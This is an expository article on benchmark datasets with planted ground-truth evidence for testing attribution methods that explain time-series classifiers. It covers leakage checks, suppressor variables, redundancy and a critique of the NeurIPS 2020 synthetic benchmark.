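# Benchmark datasets for testing explanations of time-series models

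## What an explanation of a time-series model is and how it can be tested

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as recordings of a patient's heartbeat, a bearing's vibration or a house's power consumption. Machine-learning models often classify such recordings very accurately, but usually without giving a reason that a person could check. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reason afterwards by marking the parts of the recording that led to the model's answer. It is hard to tell whether they mark the right parts, so researchers have built datasets in which they know where the decisive part of every recording is.

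An electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, records the heart's electrical activity. A clinical ECG usually has twelve leads, which record the heart from different positions at the same time. The recording can be written as a table of numbers, with a row for each moment and a column for each lead. In their review *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) call the moments time steps and the parallel signals channels. Each cell of the table holds the input value for one time step on one channel. Ten seconds of ECG at 100 measurements per second gives 1,000 time steps on 12 channels, or 12,000 cells.

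A classifier is a function that takes this table and returns a probability for each class, such as "healthy" or "right bundle branch block", a fault in how the electrical signal travels through the heart. Engineers train it on many labelled recordings, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. An explanation method then takes the trained classifier and one recording and gives each cell a number, called its attribution, relevance or saliency, for how much that cell counted in the prediction. A positive attribution means that the cell's value raised the probability of the predicted class, and a negative one means that it lowered it. Software usually draws the attributions as a heatmap over the curve. Cardiologists recognise right bundle branch block partly by an M-shaped pattern in the lead called V1, so one would hope the heatmap highlights that pattern.

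### The main families of method

The simplest attribution is a gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as one input value changes slightly. Gradients can mislead when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

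Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zeros. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies each value's average gradient by the change in that value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. DeepLIFT, a related method, also compares the input with a reference, but passes the difference in output back through the network layer by layer.

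Shapley-value methods come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among the players who earned it together. In a model explanation, the players are the input values. All of them start hidden and are revealed one at a time, and the change in the output is recorded at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that, among methods that write the output as a sum of contributions, only this division has three properties they consider desirable. One is that an input's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model rises. With 12,000 cells there are too many orders to try, so Shapley Value Sampling uses a random selection of them, while KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many partly hidden versions of the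 input.

Most models cannot accept blank cells, so these methods fill the cells they hide with values from other recordings, as if each cell were independent of the rest. Theissler and colleagues point out that neighbouring time steps are not independent. An ECG with pieces of another patient's ECG spliced into it is not realistic, and the model may respond to the splices.

Zeiler and Fergus applied a cruder method, occlusion, to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered one part of the picture after another with a grey square and watched how the classifier's output changed. For a time series, occlusion replaces a window of time steps, and the window's attribution is the output for the original recording minus the output for the altered one. Because occlusion usually covers one window at a time, it can miss evidence that is repeated. For example,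 bundle branch block typically shows in beat after beat, so covering a single beat may hardly change the output.

Instead of trying windows one by one, an optimiser can learn a mask, which is a table of weights that hides as much of the input as possible while the prediction stays the same. Whatever the optimiser cannot hide counts as important. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking methods as the dominant approach for time series. Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced a well-known one, Dynamask, in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021). Dynamask can hide a value by blending it into an average of the same channel's earlier values, as *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) does with hospital records. One penalty keeps the mask sparse, and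 another discourages abrupt jumps in importance between time steps. In benchmark datasets, "mask" also refers to the answer key, but a learned mask is an explanation and therefore one of the things being tested.

### Why looking at the map does not settle it

A quick look is often enough to tell whether an explanation of an image classifier is plausible. Theissler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a rooster. If the heatmap highlights the comb, anyone can see that this makes sense. Most people see no such recognisable feature in a time series. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, trained a model to tell male from female speakers by their pronunciation of the digit nine. When they plotted the attributions over the sound wave, the attributions were scattered across peaks and troughs. They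 were not necessarily wrong, but no listener or engineer could have said whether they were right. When the team plotted the attributions by frequency instead, the highest ones fell within the normal range of the speaker's voice, roughly 90 to 155 hertz for men and 165 to 255 for women.

Experts do better on signals they know, but by less than one might expect. Theissler and colleagues report a study in which two doctors examined the stretches of ECG highlighted by a model's built-in attention weights. The doctors saw no medical significance in them, because the highlighting never covered a whole interval of the kind doctors reason with. On another dataset, they accepted about half of the explanations. Their judgment matters if doctors are to use the system. But a model need not use whole intervals, so the highlighted fragments could still have been what it used.

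Different methods produce different maps for the same model, so somebody has to choose between them. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) applied four methods, all based on Shapley values or DeepLIFT, to one network that makes diagnoses from ECGs, and got four clearly different maps.

Part of the reason is that the methods measure slightly different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both. On the straight path from the baseline to the inputs, the first input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. A Shapley method changes the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time. Whichever input changes first has no effect, since the other is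 still zero, and whichever changes second raises the output to 1. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 1/2. Neither answer is wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

Some of the disagreement between explanations comes from the software used to compute them. Peter and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on 443 ECGs with two software packages, using the same zero baseline and 50 steps along the path. The two rankings of cells had an average correlation of −0.14, and the correlation did not exceed 0.5 on any recording. Only one of the packages highlighted the M-shaped pattern. The other four methods they compared gave identical results in both packages, so the problem is not general, but the name of a method is not always enough to determine its output.

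### Three ways of testing

In the oldest test, researchers show the map to an observer or a specialist and ask whether it highlights what they expect. Theissler and colleagues found that papers on time series rely heavily on examples picked by their own authors, and that user studies are rare. The test measures plausibility, and Turbé and colleagues object that it assumes the network solves the task with the same features as a human expert. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found in 2018 that certain methods produced maps that experts liked but that did not depend on the model at all, and so could hardly have explained it.

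A perturbation test doesn't need human judges. It replaces the values that the explanation method ranked highest with uninformative ones, runs the model again, and measures how far the output or the accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those values, which is the right thing to test. The test also works on real recordings without a known correct explanation, which is probably why it is so common. Of the 52 evaluation measures that Peter and colleagues counted in six software packages, 27 are perturbation tests and 15 compare attributions with a known answer.

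Removing information from a time series is often difficult because no value clearly stands for missing information. Zero can be an ordinary reading in one dataset and the sign of a dead sensor in another. Altered recordings may also differ from anything in the training data. With this distribution shift, the model's output can fall because the input is unusual, not because information was removed. One proposal, ROAR, also removes the important values from the training data and retrains the model. Turbé and colleagues reply that the retrained model may not use the same features as the one being tested. They prefer to corrupt random parts of the recordings during the original training, so that the model has already been trained on such recordings when it is tested.

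Even careful tests give results that depend on their details. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared nine explanation methods on six measures of quality, and no method was best on all of them. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) also measures how much the fall in score varies from one recording to the next, because the average alone is incomplete. A test that replaces values and measures the change in output may also be circular. Occlusion and learned masks find important values in the same way, so they should have an advantage, at least if the test uses similar replacement values.

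The remaining approach is to make data for which the answer is known. The maker inserts a pattern that determines the class, called the planted evidence, into a background signal that carries no information about the label, such as random noise. Baer (2026) gives an example in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such datasets. Each series has 100 time steps, 30 of which contain a smooth pulse in one class or a burst of oscillation in the other. The pattern's position varies from series to series. The package stores each series with a ground-truth mask, a table of the same size with ones where the pattern lies and zeros elsewhere. Researchers train a model on the series, run an explanation method, and compute a localisation score, which measures how well the high attributions coincide with the pattern marked in the mask and can be calculated with several formulas.

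Testing with planted evidence doesn't replace any input values, so it avoids the arguments about replacement values and distribution shift. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses planted evidence for this reason, to support results on real data that depend on choices in the perturbation protocol. However, every dataset with a known answer that Peter and colleagues found in the six packages was artificial, and they consider it unclear how closely such data resemble real recordings.

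### Evidence in the data and evidence the model uses

A ground-truth mask can be the wrong standard for judging an explanation, because it marks what determines the label in the data, while an explanation should report what the model used. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish these two notions of ground truth and say that a good explanation must follow the model even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

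A faithful explanation can differ from the mask even in ordinary cases. Suppose that series of one class contain a bump 30 time steps long and series of the other contain only noise. A model may need only the top of the bump, perhaps five steps, to tell them apart. A faithful explanation then highlights those five steps and omits the other 25 marked as evidence in the mask. Turbé and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier benchmark and add that the model may also use information from outside the marked region.

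The model may also not use the bump's shape at all. A bump raises the average of the whole series, so a model that only computes the average can separate the classes quite well. Such an unintended cue is called a shortcut. This model's gradient is the same at all 100 steps, so a gradient map is flat and scores badly, though it describes the model correctly. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the gradient by the input values, which are larger inside the bump, so it scores well. Anyone comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that the model detects the bump and that Integrated Gradients had revealed this.

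The usual defence of testing explanations against a planted pattern, as Baer states it, is that if only the pattern distinguishes the classes and the model is highly accurate, the model probably relies on the pattern. This is reasonable, but Baer adds that it fails when the data contain a shortcut, and high accuracy does not show whether the model used the whole pattern or only part of it. A low localisation score can therefore mean that the explanation method is bad, or that the method is good but the model solved the task in some other way. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier given up on separating these two kinds of error by experiment and turned to mathematical axioms instead. Researchers who stay with experiments also need to test the model itself, for example by removing the planted pattern and checking that the prediction changes.

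## What a valid ground-truth dataset must guarantee

Since a low localisation score can also be the fault of the model, whoever makes a dataset should leave the model as few ways as possible to solve the task without the planted evidence. In practice this comes down to eight requirements:

1. The maker knows where the evidence lies in every single series.
2. Nothing outside the evidence predicts the label.
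3. The label depends on order or shape in time, and not on a static statistic such as the mean.
4. The evidence spans more than one channel.
5. Its position varies from series to series.
6. The maker can tune the difficulty.
7. Users know which replacement values carry no information.
8. The code, the random seeds and the split into training and test data are public.

Most of the examples below use one small dataset. Each series has a single channel with 100 time steps of noise, drawn independently at each step with a standard deviation of 1. In half of the series, the maker adds a rectangular bump that raises 30 consecutive steps by 1.5.

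### Where the evidence lies

A localisation score needs a mask for every series, so it isn't enough to know that a class contains a bump somewhere. Baer's package builds each series as x = n + f, where n is the background and f is the pattern, which is zero outside the window marked in the mask.

Processing the series after the pattern is added can make the mask wrong. Cropping or resampling shifts the pattern, and a moving average over nine steps spreads it four steps beyond each end of the window. The mask can also be too wide even before processing. A smooth pulse fades towards the ends of its window, where the noise can be much larger than the pulse, yet the mask still marks those steps as evidence. To check for both faults, the dataset's maker can process the background alone in the same way and subtract it from the finished series. The difference should be zero outside the mask and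 clearly visible inside it.

If the planted pattern is always in the same position, a method that returns the same explanation map for every series can score very well. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) used small synthetic images that all had a pattern planted in the same place. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two of the highest-scoring methods, produced maps for single images that closely matched their average maps for the whole dataset and barely showed the features of the individual image.

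Random placement doesn't quite solve this. A 30-step window fits into 100 steps at 71 positions. If all of them are equally likely, the middle steps belong to the evidence in 42% of the series with a bump, and the first step in only 1.4%. A fixed map can exploit this by rating each step by how often it belongs to the evidence, ignoring both the model and the input. One common measure is the probability that a random step inside the evidence window outranks a random step outside it. On this measure, the fixed map scores about 0.68 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

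*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar weakness in benchmarks for models that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In some of these benchmarks, a random node or edge was enough to recover the ground truth. The maker of a time-series dataset should therefore score a fixed map first and publish the result as a baseline for real methods to beat.

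### Other cues to the label

The bump dataset violates the third requirement badly. The mean of 100 noise values has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the bump raises the mean by 0.45. Checking only whether the mean exceeds 0.225 classifies about 99% of the series correctly.

Rescaling each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 removes the information in the mean and variance, but it leaks the label into the background. Subtracting the raised mean pushes the background of a bump series down to about −0.37, while the background of a noise series stays around 0. A classifier that receives only the steps outside the window can then be right more than 99% of the time, so the dataset violates the second requirement instead. The same leak can occur in Baer's example of a pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other if the software rescales each series after adding the pattern, because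 the pulse raises the mean and an oscillation over whole periods does not. Rescaling the entire dataset with a single mean and standard deviation avoids this leak but does not remove the difference in means between the classes.

A safer design uses patterns that cannot differ in any static statistic. One class could contain a ramp that rises over 30 steps, and the other the same ramp reversed. Both ramps add the same values in a different order, so with independent noise the mean, variance and maximum have exactly the same distribution in both classes.

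When they can, models do use cues that don't depend on order. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) presents a graph network that can be converted into readable decision trees. On a standard protein dataset, the network counted how often certain chemical structures occurred and ignored how they were connected. Counting nodes in a graph corresponds to averaging over a time series.

Turbé and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), because its label depends on a static shift in part of the series. A NeurIPS reviewer had already raised a related objection, that six of the benchmark's seven datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time. The reviewer asked for data from processes that unfold in time, such as state-space models. Such data would make the background more realistic, but the label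 could still depend on the mean.

### The leakage checks

The dataset's maker can test for such cues by training a new classifier on each of the inputs below and measuring its accuracy on held-out series. With two equally frequent classes, chance accuracy is 50%.

| Step | Input to the classifier | Expected accuracy | A different result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean, variance and maximum of each channel | Near chance | A static statistic predicts the label |
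| 2 | All values, in random order | Near chance | Some other order-free statistic predicts it |
| 3 | The background alone, with the evidence cut out of the finished series | Near chance | The label leaks into the background, or into the position of the evidence |
| 4 | The evidence alone, set into newly drawn background | Near the ceiling | The evidence is incomplete or too weak |
| 5 | The complete series | The same as in step 4 | If higher, the original background helps |

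A logistic regression and a small decision tree are enough for the first step. The last three steps need a classifier at least as powerful as the model under test, because a weaker one may miss a leak that the model finds. If one class has no pattern, the maker has to cut windows of the same length out of that class's series too, or the gap itself will predict the label. The maker should do the cutting after all rescaling, because the untouched background n would not show the leak described above.

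The accuracy must be measured on series that were not used for training. Wilming and colleagues included a control without any class information, with 64 pixels per image and 800 training images. Their classifier reached 60% accuracy on the training images purely by fitting noise, and 50% on new ones. Even on new series, accuracy varies around 50% by chance. With 200 test series, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so 55% is not unusual. With 2,000 series, it is 1.1 points, and 55% would be strong evidence of a leak.

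Baer's package only generates series and scores explanations, so its users have to run these checks themselves.

### Channels, difficulty and replacement values

Real recordings usually have several channels, and an explanation has to pick out the right ones. A dataset doesn't test this if the model can predict the class from one channel. Turbé and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise right bundle branch block relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors also use criteria from other leads. In their synthetic dataset, the network needs at least two features to predict the class.

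The ramps offer a simple way to do the same. Each of two channels contains a rising or a falling ramp, chosen at random, and the label records whether the two directions agree. A classifier given only one channel cannot beat 50% accuracy, which training on each channel separately confirms, while a classifier given both can be perfect. An ordinary heatmap can mark both ramps but not the relation between them, which Peter and colleagues describe as a general limit of heatmaps. A good localisation score on such data therefore shows only that the method found where the ramps are.

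The difficulty of the task affects how much of the evidence a model needs. If the location of a bump of height h is known and a model averages k of its 30 steps, the best accuracy it can reach is Φ(h√k / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reaching 99% accuracy requires h√k to be at least 4.65. At a height of 3, three steps are enough, while at a height of 1 the model needs 22. At 0.5, even all 30 steps only give 91%, which is then the ceiling for the fourth check. A very easy task therefore leaves the mask covering many steps the model doesn't use, while a very hard one produces a weak model whose explanations are of little use for judging the method. For the bump, a height near 1 is a reasonable compromise. For other patterns, the maker has to try several levels of difficulty to find the right one.

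A setting with no signal is also useful, because an explanation method that scores well there reveals a fault in the masks or the scoring. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal, every method scored at chance.

Many explanation methods need replacement values, and so does any test that removes the evidence. Even when the background is noise with a mean of zero, a run of 30 zeros is unlike anything in the model's training data. Makers of synthetic data can generate replacements with the program that produced the background. If neighbouring steps are correlated, the new piece must also join smoothly onto the values around it. Turbé and colleagues corrupt series during training. For each batch, they choose a fraction between 0 and 80% and overwrite blocks of one to seven steps with random values from a normal distribution that matches the scaling of the data.

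Finally, the code, seeds and splits should be public, since a small change in processing can introduce a leak. According to Baer, most studies have written their own generators. His package lets researchers share the full definition of a dataset as a short text file, with separate seeds for the training and test series. Others can then regenerate the dataset and compare it with the original value by value. It also helps to publish several datasets, since one is a small sample of what a generator can produce. By using 100 datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images, Wilming and colleagues could report the spread of each method's score.

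### Suppressor variables

A cell can be independent of the label on its own and still be needed to predict it accurately. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Suppose one channel records x1 = s + d and another records x2 = d, where s is a signal, d is an independent disturbance such as electrical hum, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of s. On its own, x2 is independent of the label. The sign of x1 matches the label only 75% of the time, because the disturbance is sometimes large enough to flip it. But x1 − x2 equals s, so a model that subtracts x2 from x1 is always right.

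Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the blood marker that indicates it differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract that sex's normal level and diagnose better. A doctor who sees a high attribution for sex may wrongly conclude that one sex has a higher risk.

The benchmark uses images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the disturbance occupies the upper left and upper right corners, so the upper right corner contains only disturbance and can act as a suppressor. Linear classifiers trained on these images were nearly perfect at the strongest signal setting. The benchmark tests whether explanations can tell pixels related to the label from the rest, and explanations are again scored by the probability that a relevant pixel outranks an irrelevant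 one.

LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, scored around 0.6 regardless of signal strength. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one input value across the dataset and measures the loss in accuracy. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, did moderately well. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave the upper right corner more weight than the lower left, where there was signal and no disturbance. Four methods, including the linear activation pattern and PatternNet, scored almost perfectly.

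The two-channel example shows where this difference comes from. The model is linear, with weights of 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, and its gradient map consists of these weights. The activation pattern instead consists of each input's covariance with the model's output, x1 − x2 = s. That covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the suppressor, x2, does not show up in the activation pattern.

Whether it should disappear depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically related to the label, because they believe people read explanations that way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the target in the real world, so a counterfactual explanation that includes one is misleading too. Those are good reasons not to draw medical conclusions from a heatmap. But the model in the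 example uses x2, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% without it. As a description of what the model uses, the gradient is correct and the activation pattern is incomplete. The low scores in this benchmark therefore don't show that LIME or SHAP misrepresent the model.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) acknowledges that the definition considers one variable at a time and that the analysis covers only linear data. If the suppressor also contains a little of the signal, its importance should no longer be zero, but the correct value is unclear. In the dataset with two ramps, no single cell is related to the label because only the combination matters, so all of the planted evidence would count as unimportant under the definition.

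Suppressors easily arise in time series without being added deliberately. If the background is a random walk or a slow seasonal wave, the steps on either side of a bump reveal its baseline level. A good model subtracts that level, so a faithful explanation highlights steps outside the mask. The random walks, seasonal signals and correlated noise that Baer's package offers as backgrounds can all have this effect. Independent noise on every step and channel does not, but it is the least realistic choice.

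The third leakage check cannot detect suppressors, since they predict nothing alone. Comparing the results of the last two checks can reveal them. In the two-channel example, the evidence alone gives 75% and the complete series gives 100%. If the maker wants to keep a correlated background, it would be sensible to mark the surrounding steps as a separate category and leave them out of the score.

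### Redundant evidence

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) describes several ways planted evidence can mislead in tests of explanations for graph networks. The usual benchmark there plants a small arrangement of nodes in a random graph and tests whether the explanation identifies it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) lists the paper's pitfalls, which include redundant evidence, explanations that a trivial method can guess, and models that are too weak or whose architecture doesn't suit the task. Little of this is specific to graphs. For example, a convolutional network that can only combine time steps within a range of 20 is a poor fit for a rule that compares two events 60 steps apart.

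Redundancy matters most for time series. Suppose a series contains two copies of a bump, either of which is enough to determine the label, and the ground-truth mask marks both. One model may detect a bump anywhere and output min(1, a + b), where a and b are 1 if the respective copy is present and 0 if not. Occlusion of one copy at a time and the gradient both give attributions of zero, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each copy 1/2, which agrees with the mask. Another model with the same accuracy may respond only to the first copy. Its correct explanation is 1 for the first copy and 0 for the second, but scoring against the mask counts the second as a miss.

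When a planted pattern appears twice in a series, the dataset's maker can check whether one copy is redundant by deleting it and retraining the model. If accuracy doesn't fall, that copy was redundant. The simplest remedy is to plant the pattern only once. If repetition is part of the task, as with heartbeats, the maker could score either copy as correct.

Redundancy within a single pattern is harder to avoid. A popular graph benchmark plants a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. It proposes searching for the most compact structure that still gives the correct prediction and using that as the ground truth. The maker of a time-series dataset would train models on shorter and shorter pieces of the pattern until accuracy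 drops. The resulting ground-truth mask is tighter, but a model may still use more than the minimum, and several pieces may work equally well. A smooth pattern will usually contain many such pieces because neighbouring steps have almost the same value.

### Classes defined by an absence

In the bump dataset, one class has no evidence. The mask for its series consists of zeros, so there is nothing inside the mask to compare with the rest. A typical model computes how strongly the series resembles a bump, subtracts a constant, and predicts "no bump" if the result is negative. For a series of pure noise, the constant decides the prediction. It doesn't belong to any cell, so the empty mask doesn't mean that the explanation should highlight the whole series. This constant is the "bias term" in Chaszczewicz's list of pitfalls. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zeros, the attributions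 also add up to roughly zero, because the baseline is itself a series without a bump and the model's output is about the same for both.

A dataset has no neutral replacement value if one class is noise with a bump and the other is noise alone. A test that overwrites the bump with fresh noise produces a perfect example of the other class rather than removing information.

Even when each class has its own pattern, a model may learn only one of them. Müller and colleagues found this on a benchmark whose graphs contain either a house or a cycle (a closed ring of nodes). Their model learned to recognise the house and treated cycles as "not houses". Explanations for the cycle graphs therefore failed, even though the model classified those graphs correctly and the ground truth marked the cycle in each one. Baer's dataset with a pulse in one class and an oscillation in the other could have the same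 problem.

A quick test for a default class is to give the trained model background without any pattern. If the model confidently assigns it to one of the two classes, it is probably treating that class as the default. Adding a third class that consists only of background should prevent this, because the absence of a pulse would no longer imply an oscillation. The localisation score would cover only the two classes with a pattern. Reporting scores for each class is also useful, because an average can hide that a method does well on one class and fails on the other because of the model.

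### Evidence without a location in time

A mask over time steps is useful only when the evidence is confined to some of those steps, as it is for a short burst of oscillation. Suppose instead that two classes differ only in the frequency of a sine wave that spans the whole series and starts at a random phase. The dataset's maker would have to mark every step as evidence, and any heatmap would then lie entirely inside the mask.

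Looking more closely at the steps doesn't help. Any single value has the same distribution in both classes, so no step says anything about the label by itself. Without noise, however, three consecutive values are enough, because in a sine wave they always satisfy

x(t−1) + x(t+1) = 2 cos(ω) · x(t),

where ω is the frequency in radians per step. As long as x(t) isn't zero, a model can calculate ω from any such triple. A series of 100 steps contains 98 triples, and the model could use any of them. This is redundancy in an extreme form. With noise, a model needs a longer stretch, roughly one second to tell 5 hertz from 6, but it can still choose which one. Two accurate models can therefore have quite different explanations, both of them correct.

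A heatmap can misrepresent a trend over the whole series. The least-squares fit, the usual way to estimate a slope, weights each value by its distance in time from the middle of the series. A model that works this way has large gradients at both ends and none at the centre. Its heatmap then looks as if something happened at the beginning and the end, when the evidence is a steady rise throughout.

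When frequencies determine the label, the dataset's maker marks those frequencies in the mask instead of marking time steps. A Fourier transform makes this possible by writing the series as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency. The explanation must also be converted from time steps to frequencies. If a method multiplies each value by its gradient, the chain rule gives the corresponding product for each wave. The sum over all waves equals the sum over all time steps, so the conversion redistributes the attribution without changing its total.

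Peter and colleagues used DFT-LRP, which combines Fourier transforms with layer-wise relevance propagation, to make their frequency maps of the spoken digit nine. Their ground truth was the known pitch ranges of male and female voices, so they did not have to plant features in the data. The demonstration is encouraging, but they show only one recording of a woman and one of a man, and they compare the maps with the pitch ranges by eye.

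There is also little software for frequency attributions. Of the 51 explanation methods in the reviewed packages, only DFT-LRP produces them, and none of the evaluation measures is designed for them. Perturbation tests are a poor substitute, because changing a single frequency can alter the signal at every time step. A localisation score avoids this problem, and researchers could calculate it over frequencies as they do over time steps if the dataset's maker publishes a frequency mask.

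## Datasets that add a signal at known places

When the evidence has a location in time, the easiest way to plant it is to add it to a background, using x = n + f from the previous section. The maker first draws the background n for every channel, then chooses a window on one or more channels for the pattern f. The program that places the pattern also writes the ground-truth mask, so nobody has to look for the evidence afterwards. If there are two channels of six steps each and the pattern covers steps 3 to 5 of the second, the rows of the mask are 0 0 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 1 1 1 0. The maker can also keep n and f separately, which makes the checks in the previous section easier.

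In the simplest version, the pattern is a constant, so f = yμM, where M is the mask, μ is the size of the shift, and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The values in the marked cells shift up in one class and down in the other, and the classes don't differ in any other way.

### Seven backgrounds and ten patterns

The best-known datasets of this kind belong to the NeurIPS benchmark of 2020, which Turbé and colleagues criticised for its static label. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells, and μ is 1 unless stated otherwise. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in their *Supplementary Material*, give formulas for most of the seven backgrounds:

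- independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1
- a sine wave plus noise
- a wave whose amplitude and frequency vary at random, plus noise
- an autoregressive process, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise
- a continuous-time relative of that process
- a non-linear process (NARMA) that depends on the ten preceding values
- a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are random curves with a chosen correlation between time steps

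Six of the seven therefore have some structure in time, which partly meets the NeurIPS reviewer's request. The channels are still independent of one another, unlike the leads of an ECG.

The planted evidence comes in ten versions. Ismail and colleagues say "feature" where this text says "channel", so a "rare feature" is a channel.

| Pattern | Where the evidence lies | Share of all cells | Versions |
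|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box | The same central block in every series | Over 35%, or under 10% | Normal, small |
| Moving box | A block whose position changes from series to series | Over 35%, or under 10% | Normal, small |
| Rare time | Most channels, during a few time steps | Under 5% | Fixed, moving |
| Rare feature | A few channels, during most time steps | Under 5% | Fixed, moving |
| Positional time | Time steps that depend on the class, on varying channels | Not stated | One |
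| Positional feature | Channels that depend on the class, at varying times | Not stated | One |

Combining each of ten patterns with each of seven backgrounds gives 70 datasets. Ismail and colleagues also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating each 28 by 28 image as a time series with 28 channels and 28 time steps.

### What the average gives away

On the independent Gaussian background, the average of all 2,500 cells has a standard deviation of 1/√2,500, or 0.02. If 35% of the cells shift by 1, the average moves by 0.35, up in one class and down in the other. The class averages are 35 standard deviations apart, so a model that only checks whether the average is positive will practically never be wrong. At 10%, the averages are ±0.1, or 10 standard deviations apart. At 5%, the upper limit for the rare patterns, the same rule is right 99.4% of the time. Its accuracy falls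 below 95% only when fewer than about 83 cells shift.

Moving the box doesn't change the overall average, so that average still reveals the label. In the two positional patterns it doesn't, as long as both classes receive the same constant, because the label then depends on where the raised cells are and not on their sign. But in the positional feature dataset, each class has its own group of channels, so the average of each channel still reveals the label. Only the positional time pattern requires a model to use timing. Even there, the time is fixed for each class, so a model can compare the averages of two fixed sets of time steps.

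A correlated background weakens the cue somewhat. With the autoregressive process, the average over all cells has a standard deviation of about 0.18, assuming the process has settled into its long-run behaviour before the first step. The sign of the average then gives about 97% accuracy for a normal-sized box but only 71% for a box covering 10% of the cells.

That background also turns the steps next to the box into suppressors. A good classifier can remove most of the background by subtracting 0.9 times the previous value from each value, which leaves only the new noise. After this subtraction, a box of height 1 contributes 1 at its first step, 0.1 at every later step and −0.9 at the first step after it ends. The best linear classifier therefore gives the original values weights of 0.91 at the first and last steps of the box, −0.9 at the steps immediately before and after it, and 0.01 at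 the box's other steps, so half of the large weights lie outside the mask. A trained network may not learn this solution, but if it does, a faithful gradient map will highlight the edges of the box and score badly.

### Right time steps, wrong channels

Ismail and colleagues trained four kinds of network on these datasets: an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the series step by step and carries a memory forward; an LSTM with an attention mechanism that lets it refer to inputs from other time steps; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis; and a transformer. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy. They applied ten explanation methods to these models, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling, and used a random ranking as a control.

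Their test combines perturbation with the ground-truth mask. It ranks the cells by attribution and selects from the top until the selected cells hold a given percentage of the total attribution, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Selecting a fixed number of cells would have worked poorly, because attributions typically fell exponentially down the ranking and neighbours in the ranking could have very different values. The test then replaces the selected cells with new values from the background process and measures the model's accuracy. It also computes precision, the share of the selected attribution that lies on planted evidence, and recall, the share of all attribution on planted evidence that lies in the selected cells.

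The test can cause a distribution shift, because a series with half of its box removed resembles neither class in the training data. Ismail and colleagues conclude that it causes none, since the replacement values come from the process that produced the data.

The main result was that the methods generally found the right time steps but gave high attributions to nearly every channel at those steps, whether or not it contained evidence. Recall over channels was therefore very high and precision very low. In the rare time datasets, for example, the maps highlighted the correct moment but not the channels involved. For the middle box and rare feature datasets, many combinations of network and method did not identify the evidence at all.

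Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the explanation method, and no method was clearly better than the others. In the LSTM, masking cells in the order given by any of the methods lowered accuracy about as much as masking them in random order. In the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply on every dataset when cells were ranked by gradient or by SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. The methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not indicate a good map.

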